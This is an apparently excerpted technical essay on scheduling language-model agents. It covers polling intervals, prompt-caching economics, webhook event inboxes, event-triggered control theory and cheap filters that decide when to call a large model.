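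An agent that watches for a single event, such as a server going down, can use the same approximation. It needs only an estimate of the current rate, and it can recalculate the interval each time it wakes.

Language models also overlook things, which the 1963 model does not allow for. Kaio and Osaki analyse the case where each inspection has a fixed probability of missing a failure and the failure rate is constant. The best schedule then has a longer wait before the first inspection and equal, shorter waits after it, because the machine is known to work at the start but may already have failed when an inspection finds nothing wrong. In one example where inspections miss one failure in ten, the first comes after 15.1 time units and the rest follow every 13.4. This result assumes that a second inspection is as likely as the first to catch a failure, which is doubtful for a language model rereading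 the same page.

### Checking more often as a deadline nears

Sometimes an agent knows roughly when an event will happen and must not miss it. Atkin and Cohen (1993) studied a spatial version of this problem in *Genetic Programming to Learn Monitoring Strategy*, where a simulated robot had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. The robot could check its distance periodically, or it could use proportional reduction, moving a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between checks. Atkin and Cohen used genetic programming, which evolves programs by keeping and recombining those that score best, to see which strategy would emerge under which conditions. The experiment confirmed some of their predictions, left others undecided and produced strategies they hadn't anticipated.

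In a later paper, *Monitoring Strategies for Embedded Agents*, Atkin and Cohen (1995) reported finding only a few general strategies, chiefly periodic monitoring and *interval reduction*, in which the agent checks more and more often as the event approaches. They speculated that there are no others. The inspection schedules above suggest that periodic monitoring and interval reduction are ends of a range, since a slowly rising failure rate shortens the gaps between inspections only slightly.

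Interval reduction works well when the agent's estimate of the time remaining becomes more precise as the event gets closer. Suppose an agent expects a long data transfer to finish in eight hours, and knows that the true time remaining is never less than half its estimate. It can safely sleep for half the estimated time, check progress, make a new estimate and repeat. If the original estimate was right, seven checks bring the agent within four minutes of the end. An agent that checked every four minutes would need about 120 checks.

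The inbox assistant would gain nothing from this strategy, because in the Poisson model a long wait doesn't bring the next item any closer.

### Estimating an unknown rate

An agent with a new task may have to learn the rate of events from its own checks. This is straightforward in an inbox, where every message has a timestamp and stays until someone removes it. But a web page, a price or a status indicator shows only its present state, so if it has changed three times since the agent last looked, the agent sees one difference.

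Cho's doctoral thesis studied this problem for web crawlers, the programs that download pages for search engines. The obvious estimate of how often a page changes, the share of visits that found a change, is too low on average. If a page averages *r* changes between visits, the Poisson model gives a chance of e^(−*r*) that it doesn't change between two visits. The estimate therefore averages 1 − e^(−*r*), which is always below *r*. For a page that averages two changes between visits, the estimate averages 0.86, which is 57 percent too low. More visits at the same spacing don't correct this, because the crawler keeps missing the same share of changes.

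The remedy is to work backwards from the visits that found no change. If their share is *q*, then *r* is about −ln *q*. This estimate becomes infinite when every visit finds a change, so Cho adds a half to both counts. With *n* visits, of which *X* found a change, the corrected estimate is

*r* ≈ −ln[(*n* − *X* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)]

If 30 of 100 visits find a change, the corrected estimate is 0.35 changes per visit instead of 0.30. Unlike the uncorrected estimate, it becomes more accurate with more visits.

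The correction matters more when checks cost more. At the inbox's best interval of 93 minutes, an average of 0.13 events arrive between checks, and the obvious estimate would be 6 percent too low. If each check cost four dollars, the best interval would be 9.8 hours and the estimate would be 32 percent too low, but that error would lengthen the calculated interval by only about a fifth.

The correction can also cause a problem early on, because the corrected estimate is exactly zero until a visit finds a change, and the square-root formula then gives an infinite interval. An agent that followed both formulas literally would never look again, so it would never discover its mistake. Its operator can prevent this by setting a maximum interval, or by having the agent start from an assumed rate and adjust it gradually.

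An agent that adjusts its interval checks at unequal spacing, which makes it harder to estimate how often the source changes, because a change found after one hour is stronger evidence of a fast-changing source than a change found after ten. Cho handles such records with maximum likelihood, choosing the rate that makes the observed results most probable. Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2020), in *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages*, later developed methods that update the estimate after each visit.

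### Sources that change too fast to follow

An agent with several sources and a limited number of checks has to divide the checks among them. Cho proved that visiting all sources equally often is always at least as good as visiting each in proportion to how often it changes, and usually better. He measured *freshness*, the share of the time that a stored copy matches the original.

A simplified example with two pages shows why. One page changes nine times a day and the other once, and the crawler can make one visit a day. Suppose a visit comes halfway through one of the page's periods between changes, when there is an even chance that the page has already changed. A visit to the slow page then has a one-half chance of keeping the copy correct for half a day, an average gain of a quarter of a day. A visit to the fast page has the same chance of keeping the copy correct for only an eighteenth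 of a day, an average gain of one thirty-sixth of a day, so the crawler should ignore the fast page. With ten visits a day it can follow both, and the best split is seven visits to the fast page and three to the slow one, rather than nine and one.

The best division of visits depends on the agent's goal. Cho calculated it for five pages that share five visits a day, first to maximise freshness and then to minimise *age*, the time since a stored copy went out of date. The last row of the table uses the square-root formula, which minimises the total waiting time of all changes.

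| Changes a day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day for the greatest freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Visits a day for the lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Visits a day for the shortest total wait | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

An assistant with several inboxes should use the last row, because every waiting item makes delay more harmful. The busiest inbox then gets the most checks, though not five times as many as the quietest. Freshness is a better measure for an agent that maintains a list of current prices. If a price changes every few seconds, polling it is pointless, because the recorded figure will be wrong again before anyone uses it.

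### OpenClaw's heartbeat

Current software mostly uses a fixed interval that the user can change. For example, OpenClaw runs personal agents that people can reach through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to its documentation, *Heartbeat*, the agent wakes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the user connects it to Anthropic's models with an account login or token.

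At each heartbeat, the language model receives a standard instruction to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, if it exists, and to follow it strictly without reviving tasks from earlier conversations. The checklist might include looking for urgent email or noting what is holding up a blocked task. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw hides from the user along with up to 300 characters of accompanying text. Adding the acknowledgement to a short warning would therefore hide the warning too, and the developers instruct the model to leave the phrase out of any alert. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send heartbeat alerts to an outside messaging service until the user chooses a destination.

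OpenClaw has several ways to avoid unnecessary runs. Users can restrict heartbeats to active hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. They can also give each task its own interval, for example 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar. OpenClaw doesn't call the model when no task is due or when the checklist file is empty. If the file is missing, it runs the heartbeat and lets the model decide what to do.

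A program can also learn what to do at each heartbeat. *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) describes a scheduler that learns from records of past activity how to choose among tasks such as planning, criticising earlier work and recalling memories. Its heartbeat still comes at regular intervals, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose its own intervals.

OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes is short for an expensive check. A heartbeat normally includes the whole conversation so far, which is about 100,000 tokens according to the documentation. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so reading that much costs $0.40 per heartbeat, or $19.20 a day for 48 heartbeats. At that price, the best interval for an inbox like the one in the example would be about three hours. OpenClaw can instead start each heartbeat in a fresh session, which reduces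 the input to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Reading that costs two cents or less, and the best interval becomes 26 to 42 minutes, close to the default. These figures exclude the cost of the model's replies and of any mail it reads.

### How prompt caching changes the interval

With *prompt caching*, the price of a check also depends on how long ago the agent last checked. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less. An agent whose heartbeats all begin with the same long history can save a lot of money if it wakes before the stored copy expires.

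Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the current rules and prices. A stored copy lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no extra charge. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or twice the normal price for a copy that lasts an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On Opus 5.5, storing a history of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50 for five minutes or $0.80 for an hour, and reading it back costs $0.02.

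The next table applies these prices to the inbox example. It counts only the cost of reading the history and the cost of delay, not the cost of storing the history the first time.

| Interval | Caching | Cost per check | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 5 minutes | 5-minute | $0.02 | $5.84 |
| 30 minutes | None | $0.40 | $19.70 |
| 30 minutes | 5-minute, expired each time | $0.50 | $24.50 |
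| 30 minutes | 1-hour | $0.02 | $1.46 |
| 42 minutes | 1-hour | $0.02 | $1.39 |
| 3.1 hours | None | $0.40 | $6.20 |

With the one-hour cache, reading the full history costs as much as reading 5,000 tokens in a fresh session, so the agent can keep the history at no extra cost. A 30-minute heartbeat costs more with the five-minute cache than with no caching, because the agent pays to store the history every time and never reuses it. Checking every five minutes is then slightly cheaper than checking every three hours without a cache.

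Caching can also make it worthwhile to check at shorter intervals than the square-root formula gives. Take a source that needs attention once a week, with the same delay cost of $1 an hour. At two cents a check the formula gives 2.6 hours, but by then the stored copy has expired and the check costs 40 cents. At 40 cents the formula gives 11.6 hours, for a total cost of $1.66 a day. Checking at intervals of just under an hour reduces the total to $0.55 a day, because the stored copy never expires and each check costs two cents. The best interval in this case depends on when the cache expires and hardly at all on how often events happen. The agent should leave a margin, because starting a run a minute too late means paying $0.80 to store the history again.

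These savings require each request to begin with the same text as the previous one. Anthropic warns that a timestamp in the stored text prevents any reuse, but an agent usually needs the current time at each heartbeat. The developer should therefore put the time and any new messages after the stored text.

How long a cache keeps stored text depends on the provider. In *Your Agentic Workflow's Cache Keepalive Costs 8x Too Much*, Maxim Khailo, a software developer who writes as mempko, measured this at four providers. In 48 trials, Anthropic's copies were still available after five minutes and always gone after ten. OpenAI's survived ten minutes in 39 of 48 trials and Google's in 20 of 24, so an agent using either of those providers gains little by checking again sooner.

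Khailo also calculated how long an agent saves money by sending otherwise useless requests to keep a stored copy from expiring. The limit was a pause of about 46 minutes, with a request every four minutes and reading priced at a tenth of normal input. By the same formula, the lower reading price for Opus 5.5 extends the limit to about 96 minutes, and the price for Fable 5.2 extends it to more than three hours. An agent that already pays for such requests can also use them to check for new events, paying extra only for the new text it reads and the reply it writes.

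## When should events wake the agent instead?

An agent needs to poll only when nothing signals a change. Many of the services that agents watch can send such signals. For example, a mail server can report a new message, and a code repository can report a failed test. An agent that wakes on these signals uses no computation during quiet periods and can start work within seconds of an event. But it no longer controls how often it runs, and it depends on signals that may arrive twice, in large bursts or not at all.

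### From signal to run

A common signal is a *webhook*, a message that one service sends to another's web address when something happens. In the simplest design, every webhook starts the agent directly. In its guide to always-on agents, Anthropic warns that two events arriving together can then start competing runs, and that a crash can lose an event. For example, if a customer sends two messages about one refund, two runs might each issue the refund.

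The guide recommends an *event inbox*, a stored list of signals between the sources and the agent. A small program called a handler writes each incoming signal to the list, and a second program, the worker, reads the list and starts a run. Timers use the same route, so a scheduled task becomes another event on the list.

| Part | What it does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Handler | Writes down each signal on arrival | A signal goes unrecorded because the agent is busy |
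| Stored list | Keeps events through a crash or restart | A crash erases events that are waiting |
| Worker | Starts runs one at a time | Two runs handle the same matter at once |
| Status of each event | Shows whether an event is waiting, in progress or finished | A run dies halfway and nobody resumes its work |
| Removal of duplicates | Discards an event already on the list | The agent acts twice on one event |
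| Timer | Adds an event at a set time | Something becomes due without any outside signal |

Duplicate webhooks are common because a service may resend one if it gets no confirmation of delivery. Cloudflare lets developers label each job with an idempotency key, which identifies repeated deliveries as the same job.

A crash can still cause a repeated action. If a run pays a refund and then crashes before marking the event as finished, the worker starts the event again. Cloudflare's software lets a program save checkpoints, so a restarted run can skip the steps it has already recorded. A crash between the payment and the checkpoint would still cause a second payment, unless the payment service recognises repeated requests.

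Letting agents sleep between events saves a lot of computing capacity. In Cloudflare's example, 10,000 agents that are each active 1 percent of the time need capacity for only about 100 at any moment.

### Resetting at a threshold instead of on a schedule

Some quantities, such as a price or the gap between a stock record and what is on the shelves, change continuously, with no single arrival to report. The agent can correct such a quantity on a schedule or whenever it has moved too far. Åström and Bernhardsson compared these two methods on a quantity that drifts randomly and returns to zero at each correction.

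Let *x* be the distance from zero, and suppose its variance (the average of *x*²) grows by one unit an hour after each reset. If the controller resets *x* every *h* hours, the variance rises steadily from 0 to *h* and then drops back. Its average is

(1/*h*) ∫₀ʰ *t* d*t* = *h*/2

The controller could instead reset *x* only when it reaches a threshold, *a* or −*a*. Since *x*² grows by one unit an hour on average and equals *a*² at every reset, the average time between resets is *a*² hours. The distribution of *x* is triangular, with a density that peaks at *x* = 0 and falls linearly to zero at either threshold, so its variance is *a*²/6. Setting *a*² equal to *h* gives the methods the same average rate of resets, and the variance is then *h*/6.

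Threshold resets therefore reduce the average variance threefold, from 1/2 to 1/6 at an average of one reset an hour. Scheduled resets would have to happen every 20 minutes to do as well. Some scheduled resets happen when the quantity has barely moved, and others come only after it has drifted a long way.

Åström and Bernhardsson also report a ratio of 4.7 against conventional periodic control, which applies a steady correction between measurements instead of an instant reset. The threefold figure better isolates the effect of timing, because both methods in that comparison use the same kind of reset. The advantage grows for unstable systems, where a deviation tends to increase by itself. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extended the comparison to a class of more complicated, second-order systems, and threshold resets again did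 better at the same average rate.

All these comparisons count corrections but ignore the computation used to monitor *x*. A controller can reset *x* at the moment it crosses the threshold only if something measures *x* continuously. That is reasonable for a thermostat, whose sensor uses almost no energy, but not for a language model, which uses computation every time it checks. If checking *x* takes as much computation as checking and then resetting it, the agent should reset *x* every time it checks, and waiting for the threshold no longer has an advantage.

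The sensor doesn't have to watch continuously, however. Åström and Bernhardsson consider one that measures at short regular intervals and triggers a reset only when a measurement exceeds the threshold. It keeps most of the advantage as long as measurements are frequent compared with resets. *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) develops this mixture of clock and events, which aims to limit control actions to the times when the system needs attention. For an agent, the equivalent is a lightweight program that reads a price every minute and wakes the language model only after a large move.

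### Bursts and the minimum gap

A polling agent's schedule limits how often it runs. An event-driven agent has no such limit unless its designer adds one. Suppose a faulty mailing list sends 2,000 messages to the example email inbox in an hour. An assistant that wakes for each one spends $200 in that hour, ten times what it usually spends in a day.

Control engineers study an extreme version of this problem, *Zeno behaviour*, in which infinitely many triggers occur in a finite time. In an idealised model of a bouncing ball, each bounce might last half as long as the one before. If the first lasts one second, the infinite series of bounces ends after two seconds, and a controller triggered by every bounce could not respond to them all.

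Paulo Tabuada showed in *Event-triggered real-time scheduling of stabilizing control tasks* (2007) how to rule this out for a broad class of systems. His controller takes a new measurement when the error in the old one, meaning the distance between the last measured state and the present state, reaches a fixed fraction σ of the present state's size. This rule looks risky, because the permitted error shrinks towards zero as the system approaches its target. Tabuada's proof follows the ratio *r* of the error to the size of the state. Each measurement returns *r* to zero. If the system changes no faster than a constant *L* times the sum of the state's size and the error, then *r* grows no faster than *L*(1 + *r*)². It therefore needs at least

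σ / [*L*(1 + σ)]

to reach σ again. With σ at one tenth and *L* at 1 per second, triggers are at least 0.09 seconds apart.

The proof depends on a law that limits how fast the system can change. No such law applies to email or to random drift. In Åström and Bernhardsson's example of drift, threshold resets are *h* hours apart on average, but two of them can come arbitrarily close together. In such cases the designer has to impose a minimum gap between events. *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems* examines two ways to do this for the kind of drifting quantity in their example, and finds that event-based control with a minimum gap can still beat periodic control.

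In the email example, a gap of five minutes between runs would limit the assistant to 12 runs in the bad hour, costing $1.20. One check covers everything unread, so the assistant still sees all 2,000 messages, and the extra wait costs at most about eight cents for each item that needs action. This calculation assumes that 2,000 messages cost no more to read than one. A minimum gap limits the number of runs, but limiting the length of each run requires a budget.

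### When interrupts crowd out the work

Overload can not only waste money but also stop a system from doing any useful work. This sometimes happened to computers that used interrupts to receive network traffic. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this state *receive livelock* in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (1997). Their kernel, the core of an operating system, ran on a router, which passes packets of data between networks.

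Each arriving packet interrupted the processor, which copied the packet into a queue. Less urgent code then took packets from the queue and sent them on. Because interrupts had priority, a fast enough stream of arrivals left no time for sending. The queue filled up, and the router went on copying packets only to throw them away. It recovered when the traffic slowed, but until then it delivered nothing.

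Mogul and Ramakrishnan measured this on a deliberately slow machine, with and without a security program that screened each packet. Their remedy combined interrupts with polling. The first packet causes an interrupt, which only records that there is work to do and starts a polling program. Interrupts from that device then stay off while the program visits each device in turn, and the program switches them back on when no work remains. This lets the router respond quickly when traffic is light and still control its processing rate when traffic is heavy.

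| Router software | Screening program | Result when packets arrive too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Output peaks at 4,700 packets a second, then falls |
| Polling without a quota | No | Output falls almost to zero |
| Polling with a small quota | No | Output stays near its peak |
| Original | Yes | Output falls above 2,000 arrivals a second and stops at about 6,000 |
| Polling with a quota | Yes | About as bad as the original |
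| Polling with a quota and pauses in input | Yes | Output peaks above 2,900 and does not collapse |

Polling alone made the problem worse, because the program could spend all its time on incoming packets and never handle outgoing ones. A *quota* fixed this by limiting how many packets the program handled before moving to the next task. A quota of eight packets gave the highest output in the range from 2 to 20. Smaller quotas wasted time switching between tasks, and larger ones quickly brought the livelock back.

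The screening program ran separately and had its own queue, so it needed a further change. The router now stopped accepting packets when that queue was three quarters full and resumed when it was one quarter full. The network card then dropped excess packets before the processor spent any time on them. The Linux kernel adopted a similar combination of interrupts and polling under the name NAPI.

Bursts also delayed packet delivery when the system used interrupts. On an older computer, a single packet reached its program in 1.23 milliseconds, but the first packet in a burst of 16 took 5.03 milliseconds because the computer copied nearly the whole burst before delivering anything.

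A language-model agent can have the same problem if it reads each new notification before finishing earlier work. If each notification takes 30 seconds to read, 120 an hour would leave it no time to act on any of them. An event inbox doesn't prevent this by itself, because the list can grow without limit while the agent sorts new arrivals. A solution much like the router's is for the agent to read a small batch, complete the actions it calls for, and only then read more. But an agent should be more reluctant than a router to discard excess notifications, because many network programs resend lost packets, while a customer may not resend a message.

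### The timer as a backstop

An agent that wakes only on events can't tell a quiet source from a broken connection. A webhook may fail to arrive, or the agent's registration with the sending service may expire. A polling agent can detect a problem when its request gets no answer. Many event-driven designs therefore also have the agent check the source on a slow timer.

The square-root formula gives the best interval for this timer. If one signal in a hundred goes missing at random, the timer has to catch only 1 percent of events, so the best interval is ten times longer than for ordinary polling. In the email example, that interval grows from 93 minutes to 15.5 hours. The timer adds about $0.31 a day in costs, half for checks and half for the delay to items whose signals went missing.

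Failures often come in runs instead. Suppose the connection breaks at an average rate *b* and stays broken until a check finds the fault. With a longer interval between checks, more events are missed and each waits longer, so the cost of delay rises with the square of the interval. The best interval is then the cube root of 3*c*/(*b*λ*d*), where, as before, *c* is the price of a check, λ the rate of events and *d* the hourly cost of delay. For a connection that fails about once in six weeks, the best interval is also a little over 15 hours.

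Timers also help an agent notice when something hasn't happened, since usually nothing sends a signal about that. For example, a supplier fails to reply, a program hangs without an error message, or an invoice falls due. Cloudflare's example project-management agent responds to webhooks and email, but it also wakes at nine every morning to look for overdue tasks. When an agent knows a deadline in advance, it can set a single timer for that moment instead of checking regularly.

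Some services can't signal when a job is finished. If a testing service can report back, Cloudflare's example agent gives it an address to notify and sleeps through the 20-minute test. For a video service that can't, the agent checks after one minute and again a minute later, then makes each gap a minute longer than the last, up to ten minutes. A 20-minute job would need seven checks, and the agent would learn that it had finished two minutes late. Lengthening gaps suit jobs that either finish soon or take very long, whereas shortening gaps suit jobs with a predictable end. Each check is a status request that doesn't involve the language model, so a few unnecessary ones do little harm.

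A backstop has to keep working during the failures it protects against. A timer can fire on schedule for days while every run it starts fails because the model's provider rejects the requests, and a log of the timer firing would look normal throughout. The agent should record each run that finishes successfully, and a separate program should raise an alarm when those records stop.

### Letting each run set the next wake-up

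In *self-triggered* control, the controller calculates each time it runs when it should run next. Suppose a water tank is 40 centimetres from overflowing and the level can't rise by more than 10 centimetres an hour. The controller can safely sleep for four hours. If the level has risen by only 10 centimetres when it wakes, it can sleep for another three. This method doesn't need a sensor to detect when a threshold is crossed, but it needs a reliable limit on how fast things can change.

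Anta and Tabuada (2008) developed schedules of this kind for a class of mathematically well-behaved systems. They prove that the controlled system still settles at its target, and report that the schedules need far less processor time than periodic control. Each run is also scheduled in advance, which makes it easier to fit several tasks onto one processor. However, the controller takes no measurements between runs. If someone opens a second pipe into the tank, the four-hour estimate will be wrong and nothing will wake the controller early.

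Claude Code uses a looser version of the same idea. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can ask it to repeat a task without specifying an interval. After each run, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour based on what it found. It waits briefly while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending, and it displays the delay and the reason for it. Unlike Anta and Tabuada's schedules, these delays aren't backed by a proof, so the one-hour maximum serves as a safety margin.

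When each run must schedule the next, a single omission can mean the agent never wakes again. If a run ends without setting a time or ending the task, Claude Code adds one wake-up about 20 minutes later. If that run sets no time either, Claude Code ends the task. A self-paced task running in the background also stops if its next wake-up comes due while the program is down, such as after a crash, and the user has to ask Claude to continue it.

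Claude Code also avoids building up a backlog of timer events. If a scheduled time passes while the model is busy, the task runs once when the model becomes free, even if it missed several runs. This works for a check, which needs only the present state, but not for a task such as sending a report for each hour, where every missed run leaves a report unsent.

Users can have an agent wake both at times it sets itself and when events occur. Claude Code's Monitor tool runs a small program in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. Anthropic says this is often faster and cheaper than repeatedly waking the model to check.

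### When each method is cheapest

Waking the agent on events is cheaper than polling when most signals matter or when there are few of them. In the email example, two items a day need action, and the table shows which method is cheaper as the total number of signals varies. Waking the assistant at every signal costs ten cents each time, with no cost for delay. A mixed method wakes it a set time after the first unread signal, so that one run can cover several.

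| Signals a day | Wake at every signal | Poll every 93 minutes | Mixed method, with its best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.20 | $3.10 | $0.20 (no delay) |
| 20 | $2.00 | $3.10 | $2.00 (no delay) |
| 31 | $3.10 | $3.10 | $2.68 (34 minutes) |
| 200 | $20.00 | $3.10 | $3.09 (85 minutes) |

Under the square-root formula, polling costs the equivalent of two checks per interval, one for the check itself and one for delay. Waking at every signal is therefore cheaper than polling if fewer than two signals arrive per interval, or 31 a day here. Collecting signals before waking becomes cheaper than waking at every signal above a lower rate, √(λ*d*/*c*), or about 22 a day. The mixed method always costs less than polling in this calculation, but the saving shrinks as signals become more frequent, and at 200 a day it is only a cent. On such a busy source, an unread message is almost always waiting,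 so waking on signals is little better than waking on a schedule. Polling is then the better choice because it needs no connection that can break.

Waking the agent on events makes more sense when delay is expensive or checks are cheap. If delay cost $100 an hour instead of $1, the best polling schedule would cost $31 a day, while waking at all 200 signals would cost $20. When the price of a check falls, the cost of waking at every signal falls in proportion, but the cost of polling falls only with the square root of the price. If prices kept falling 13-fold each year, as they have recently, then after two years, with delay at $1 an hour, waking at all 200 signals would cost $0.12 a day, compared with $0.24 for polling.

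These figures leave out the backstop, which an event-driven agent needs and a polling agent doesn't. Adding its $0.31 a day hardly affects the comparison at 2 signals a day, but at 30 it makes polling cheaper than waking at every signal. The largest possible saving in the example comes from ignoring the 198 signals that need no action. If a separate program could do that perfectly, waking for the other two would cost $0.20 a day plus the cost of running the program.

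## Can a cheap filter decide when to call the expensive model?

A program may save the email assistant money even though it can't perfectly pick out the two messages a day that need action. A *filter* is a cheap program that scores every event and calls the large model only when the score is above a threshold. It may be a rule that lets through mail from known customers, a script that compares a price with a limit, or a small trained model. *ProAgent* (2025) applies the same idea to sensing in augmented-reality glasses. Sensors that use few resources run continuously, and the system turns on richer perception only when needed.

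### What a filter costs and saves

Suppose *n* items a day need action and *m* do not. The filter costs *f* per item, catches a share *r* of the items that need action and lets through a share *a* of the rest. Each item it lets through costs one check, *c*, and each miss costs *M*. The daily cost is

(*n* + *m*)*f* + *c*(*rn* + *am*) + (1 − *r*)*nM*

In the email example, the large model costs $20 a day if it checks each of the 200 items separately. A filter that costs $0.0001 an item would cost two cents a day to run. If it catches 95 percent of the items that need action and lets through 10 percent of the rest, it calls the large model for 1.9 items that need action and 19.8 that don't, which costs $2.17. It also misses one item that needs action every ten days, and at $20 per miss that adds $2.00 a day. The total is $4.19 a day.

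If a miss costs $200, the total rises to $22.19, and the assistant would do better without the filter. The filter breaks even when a miss costs about $178. A looser filter, which lets more through, can still save money above that point.

| Filter | Daily cost if a miss costs $20 | Daily cost if a miss costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| None: the large model reads every item | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Catches 95%, lets through 10% of the rest | $4.19 | $22.19 |
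| Catches 99%, lets through 30% of the rest | $6.56 | $10.16 |
| Drops everything | $40.00 | $400.00 |

If one check can cover a whole batch for the price of a single item, polling every 93 minutes costs $3.10 a day, less than any of these. But under that assumption, the assistant can also read everything unread whenever the filter wakes it. A missed item is then delayed by about 1.1 hours instead of costing $20, and the filter's total falls to $2.30 a day. Filters help most when items are so long that reading a batch costs much more than reading one, or when delay is expensive. If each hour of delay costs $100, the best polling schedule costs $31 a day, while the filter costs $4.19.

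The filter has to be very cheap because it runs on everything, and a small language model may not be cheap enough. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of a pair of models in which the small model's input price was 28 percent of the large one's. At that ratio, filtering the inbox would cost $5.52 a day, and the total would be $9.69 instead of $4.19.

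### Where to set the threshold

An item is worth passing to the expensive model if its chance of needing action is above *c*/*M*, the lower limit for a worthwhile check. This limit is 0.5 percent when a miss costs $20 and 0.05 percent when it costs $200. Items that the 95 percent filter drops have a 0.056 percent chance of needing action, so dropping them saves money when a miss costs $20 but not when it costs $200. Because both limits are so low, a filter can be good even if most of the items it passes on need no action, as is the case for about nine in ten here.

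Overall accuracy is a poor guide when few items matter. A filter that dropped everything would classify about 99 percent of the inbox correctly, while the $4.19 filter classifies only about 90 percent correctly. Hou and colleagues saw a similar effect in a comparison of four systems that use a cheap model to avoid calls to a large one. They measured *F1*, which combines *precision* (the share of selected items that are correct) with *recall* (the share of relevant items that are selected). When only a tenth of the documents were relevant, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points, even though the accuracy of two of them hardly changed as relevant documents became rarer. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes an alternative for filtering tasks, in which the user sets a target for recall.

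As with LookOut, a cost-based threshold works only if the scores are realistic probabilities, and they often aren't. Hou and colleagues found that small language models were usually overconfident and that thresholds needed recalibrating for each task. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried a cost-based threshold before training their model to estimate probabilities. The threshold achieved an F1 of 47 percent, compared with 81 percent for a plain cutoff at one half, a difference they attribute to poor calibration.

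Telling a small model how serious different mistakes would be may not help. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), this information alone barely improved a 9-billion-parameter model's decisions about when to hand a case over. When the model also reasoned before deciding, it made the best choice in 78.8 percent of cases. But reasoning adds computation to every filtering decision, so it is usually simpler to have the model produce a score and let ordinary code compare it with a threshold.

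Some small models can also finish easy cases themselves. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for when such a model should hand over. If the small model's own remaining computation costs almost nothing, it should do so when its chance of being right falls below

*q* − *γ*/*L*

where *q* is the large model's chance of being right, *γ* the price of calling it and *L* the cost of an error. With a large model that is right 95 percent of the time, a ten-cent call and a $20 error, the small model should hand over unless it is at least 94.5 percent sure.

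Fu and colleagues use a related method within a single model. The model makes a quick estimate and reasons at length only when that estimate is close to the threshold, where more thought is most likely to change the decision. It did so in about 11 percent of cases. F1 rose from 83.1 to 88.2 percent, while average token use rose only from 510 to 541. Reasoning at length about every case used 693 tokens on average and scored 86.8 percent, but a 1.4-point difference means little on a test of 233 events.

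Building a filter also costs money. In one system that Hou and colleagues tested, a language-model agent searches for simpler preliminary questions to ask about each document. Its tokens cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the large model on everything. The simplest system, which asks a small language model the original question, avoided 83 percent of calls to the large model on average and met its accuracy target in 98 percent of runs. An agent that runs for months can spread the set-up cost over far more items than these tests did, but it will have to recalibrate the filter as its mail changes.

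### A graph model in place of a language model

Early agents of this kind had no separate filter. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model look at every event on a person's computer and either suggest a task or stay silent, so the model had to run in full even when it stayed silent. They trained models on 6,790 simulated events, generated largely with GPT-4o, and tested them on 233 events based on real activity. The best model reached an F1 score of 66.5 percent, and about half of its suggestions were unwanted.

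A temporal-graph controller from 2026 decides whether to call the language model. It represents a session as a graph, with a node for each event and for each file, application, web address or search query involved. Links connect each event to its entities and to the next event. A small neural network passes information along the links and outputs the probability that the current event calls for a suggestion, along with a relevance score for each entity connected to that event. If the probability reaches one half, the language model runs and receives the scored entities and the recent history.

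The controller takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. The fastest call to a commercial language model in the same tests took 1.5 seconds. Its developers compared nine trigger designs, including their own, ranging from a table of verbs to fine-tuned language models. They measured how often each design scored a randomly chosen event that required a suggestion higher than one that didn't. The graph controller did so 74 percent of the time and the best language model 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

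Adding the controller raised F1 by an average of 16.7 points across 14 language models. The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time to identify where the gain came from.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's original instructions, no controller | 57.3% |
| New writing instructions, no controller | 61.3% |
| Controller decides when to run, but the entities are random | 65.4% |
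| Controller supplies the entities, but the model runs at every event | 70.7% |
| Complete controller | 74.0% |

Deciding when to run adds only 3.2 points to a system that already has the right entities, while supplying the right entities instead of random ones adds 8.6. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better instructions and telling the model what to write about. Weaker models also gained far more than stronger ones. Qwen3-8B improved by 46 points, compared with 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.1 for GPT-5.4.

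The controller is fast, but it saves few calls. At its normal threshold, it calls the language model for about 81 percent of the test events. A filter that let through 81 percent of the example inbox would cut the daily cost of checks only from $20 to about $16. The call rate is high partly because about a quarter of the test events require a suggestion, compared with 1 percent of the inbox messages. This difference also makes the results weak evidence of how well the controller would find rare events.

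### What the labels and the judge measure

The controller learned when to trigger from Lu and colleagues' training data. An event counted as needing help if the data contained a suggestion at that point, as it did for 88 percent of the labelled events. But the model that judges the benchmark marks silence as wrong at only about 34 percent of the test events. The training labels thus mostly record where an earlier system made a suggestion, which is weak evidence that a person wanted one.

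The F1 scores depend on that judge, a language model that Lu and colleagues trained on 1,640 labelled examples to imitate human annotators. On a further 120 examples, it matched the annotators with an F1 of 91.8 percent. Lu and colleagues also count staying silent when no help is needed towards recall, so a recall of 97 percent on this benchmark doesn't mean that the agent misses 3 percent of the events that matter.

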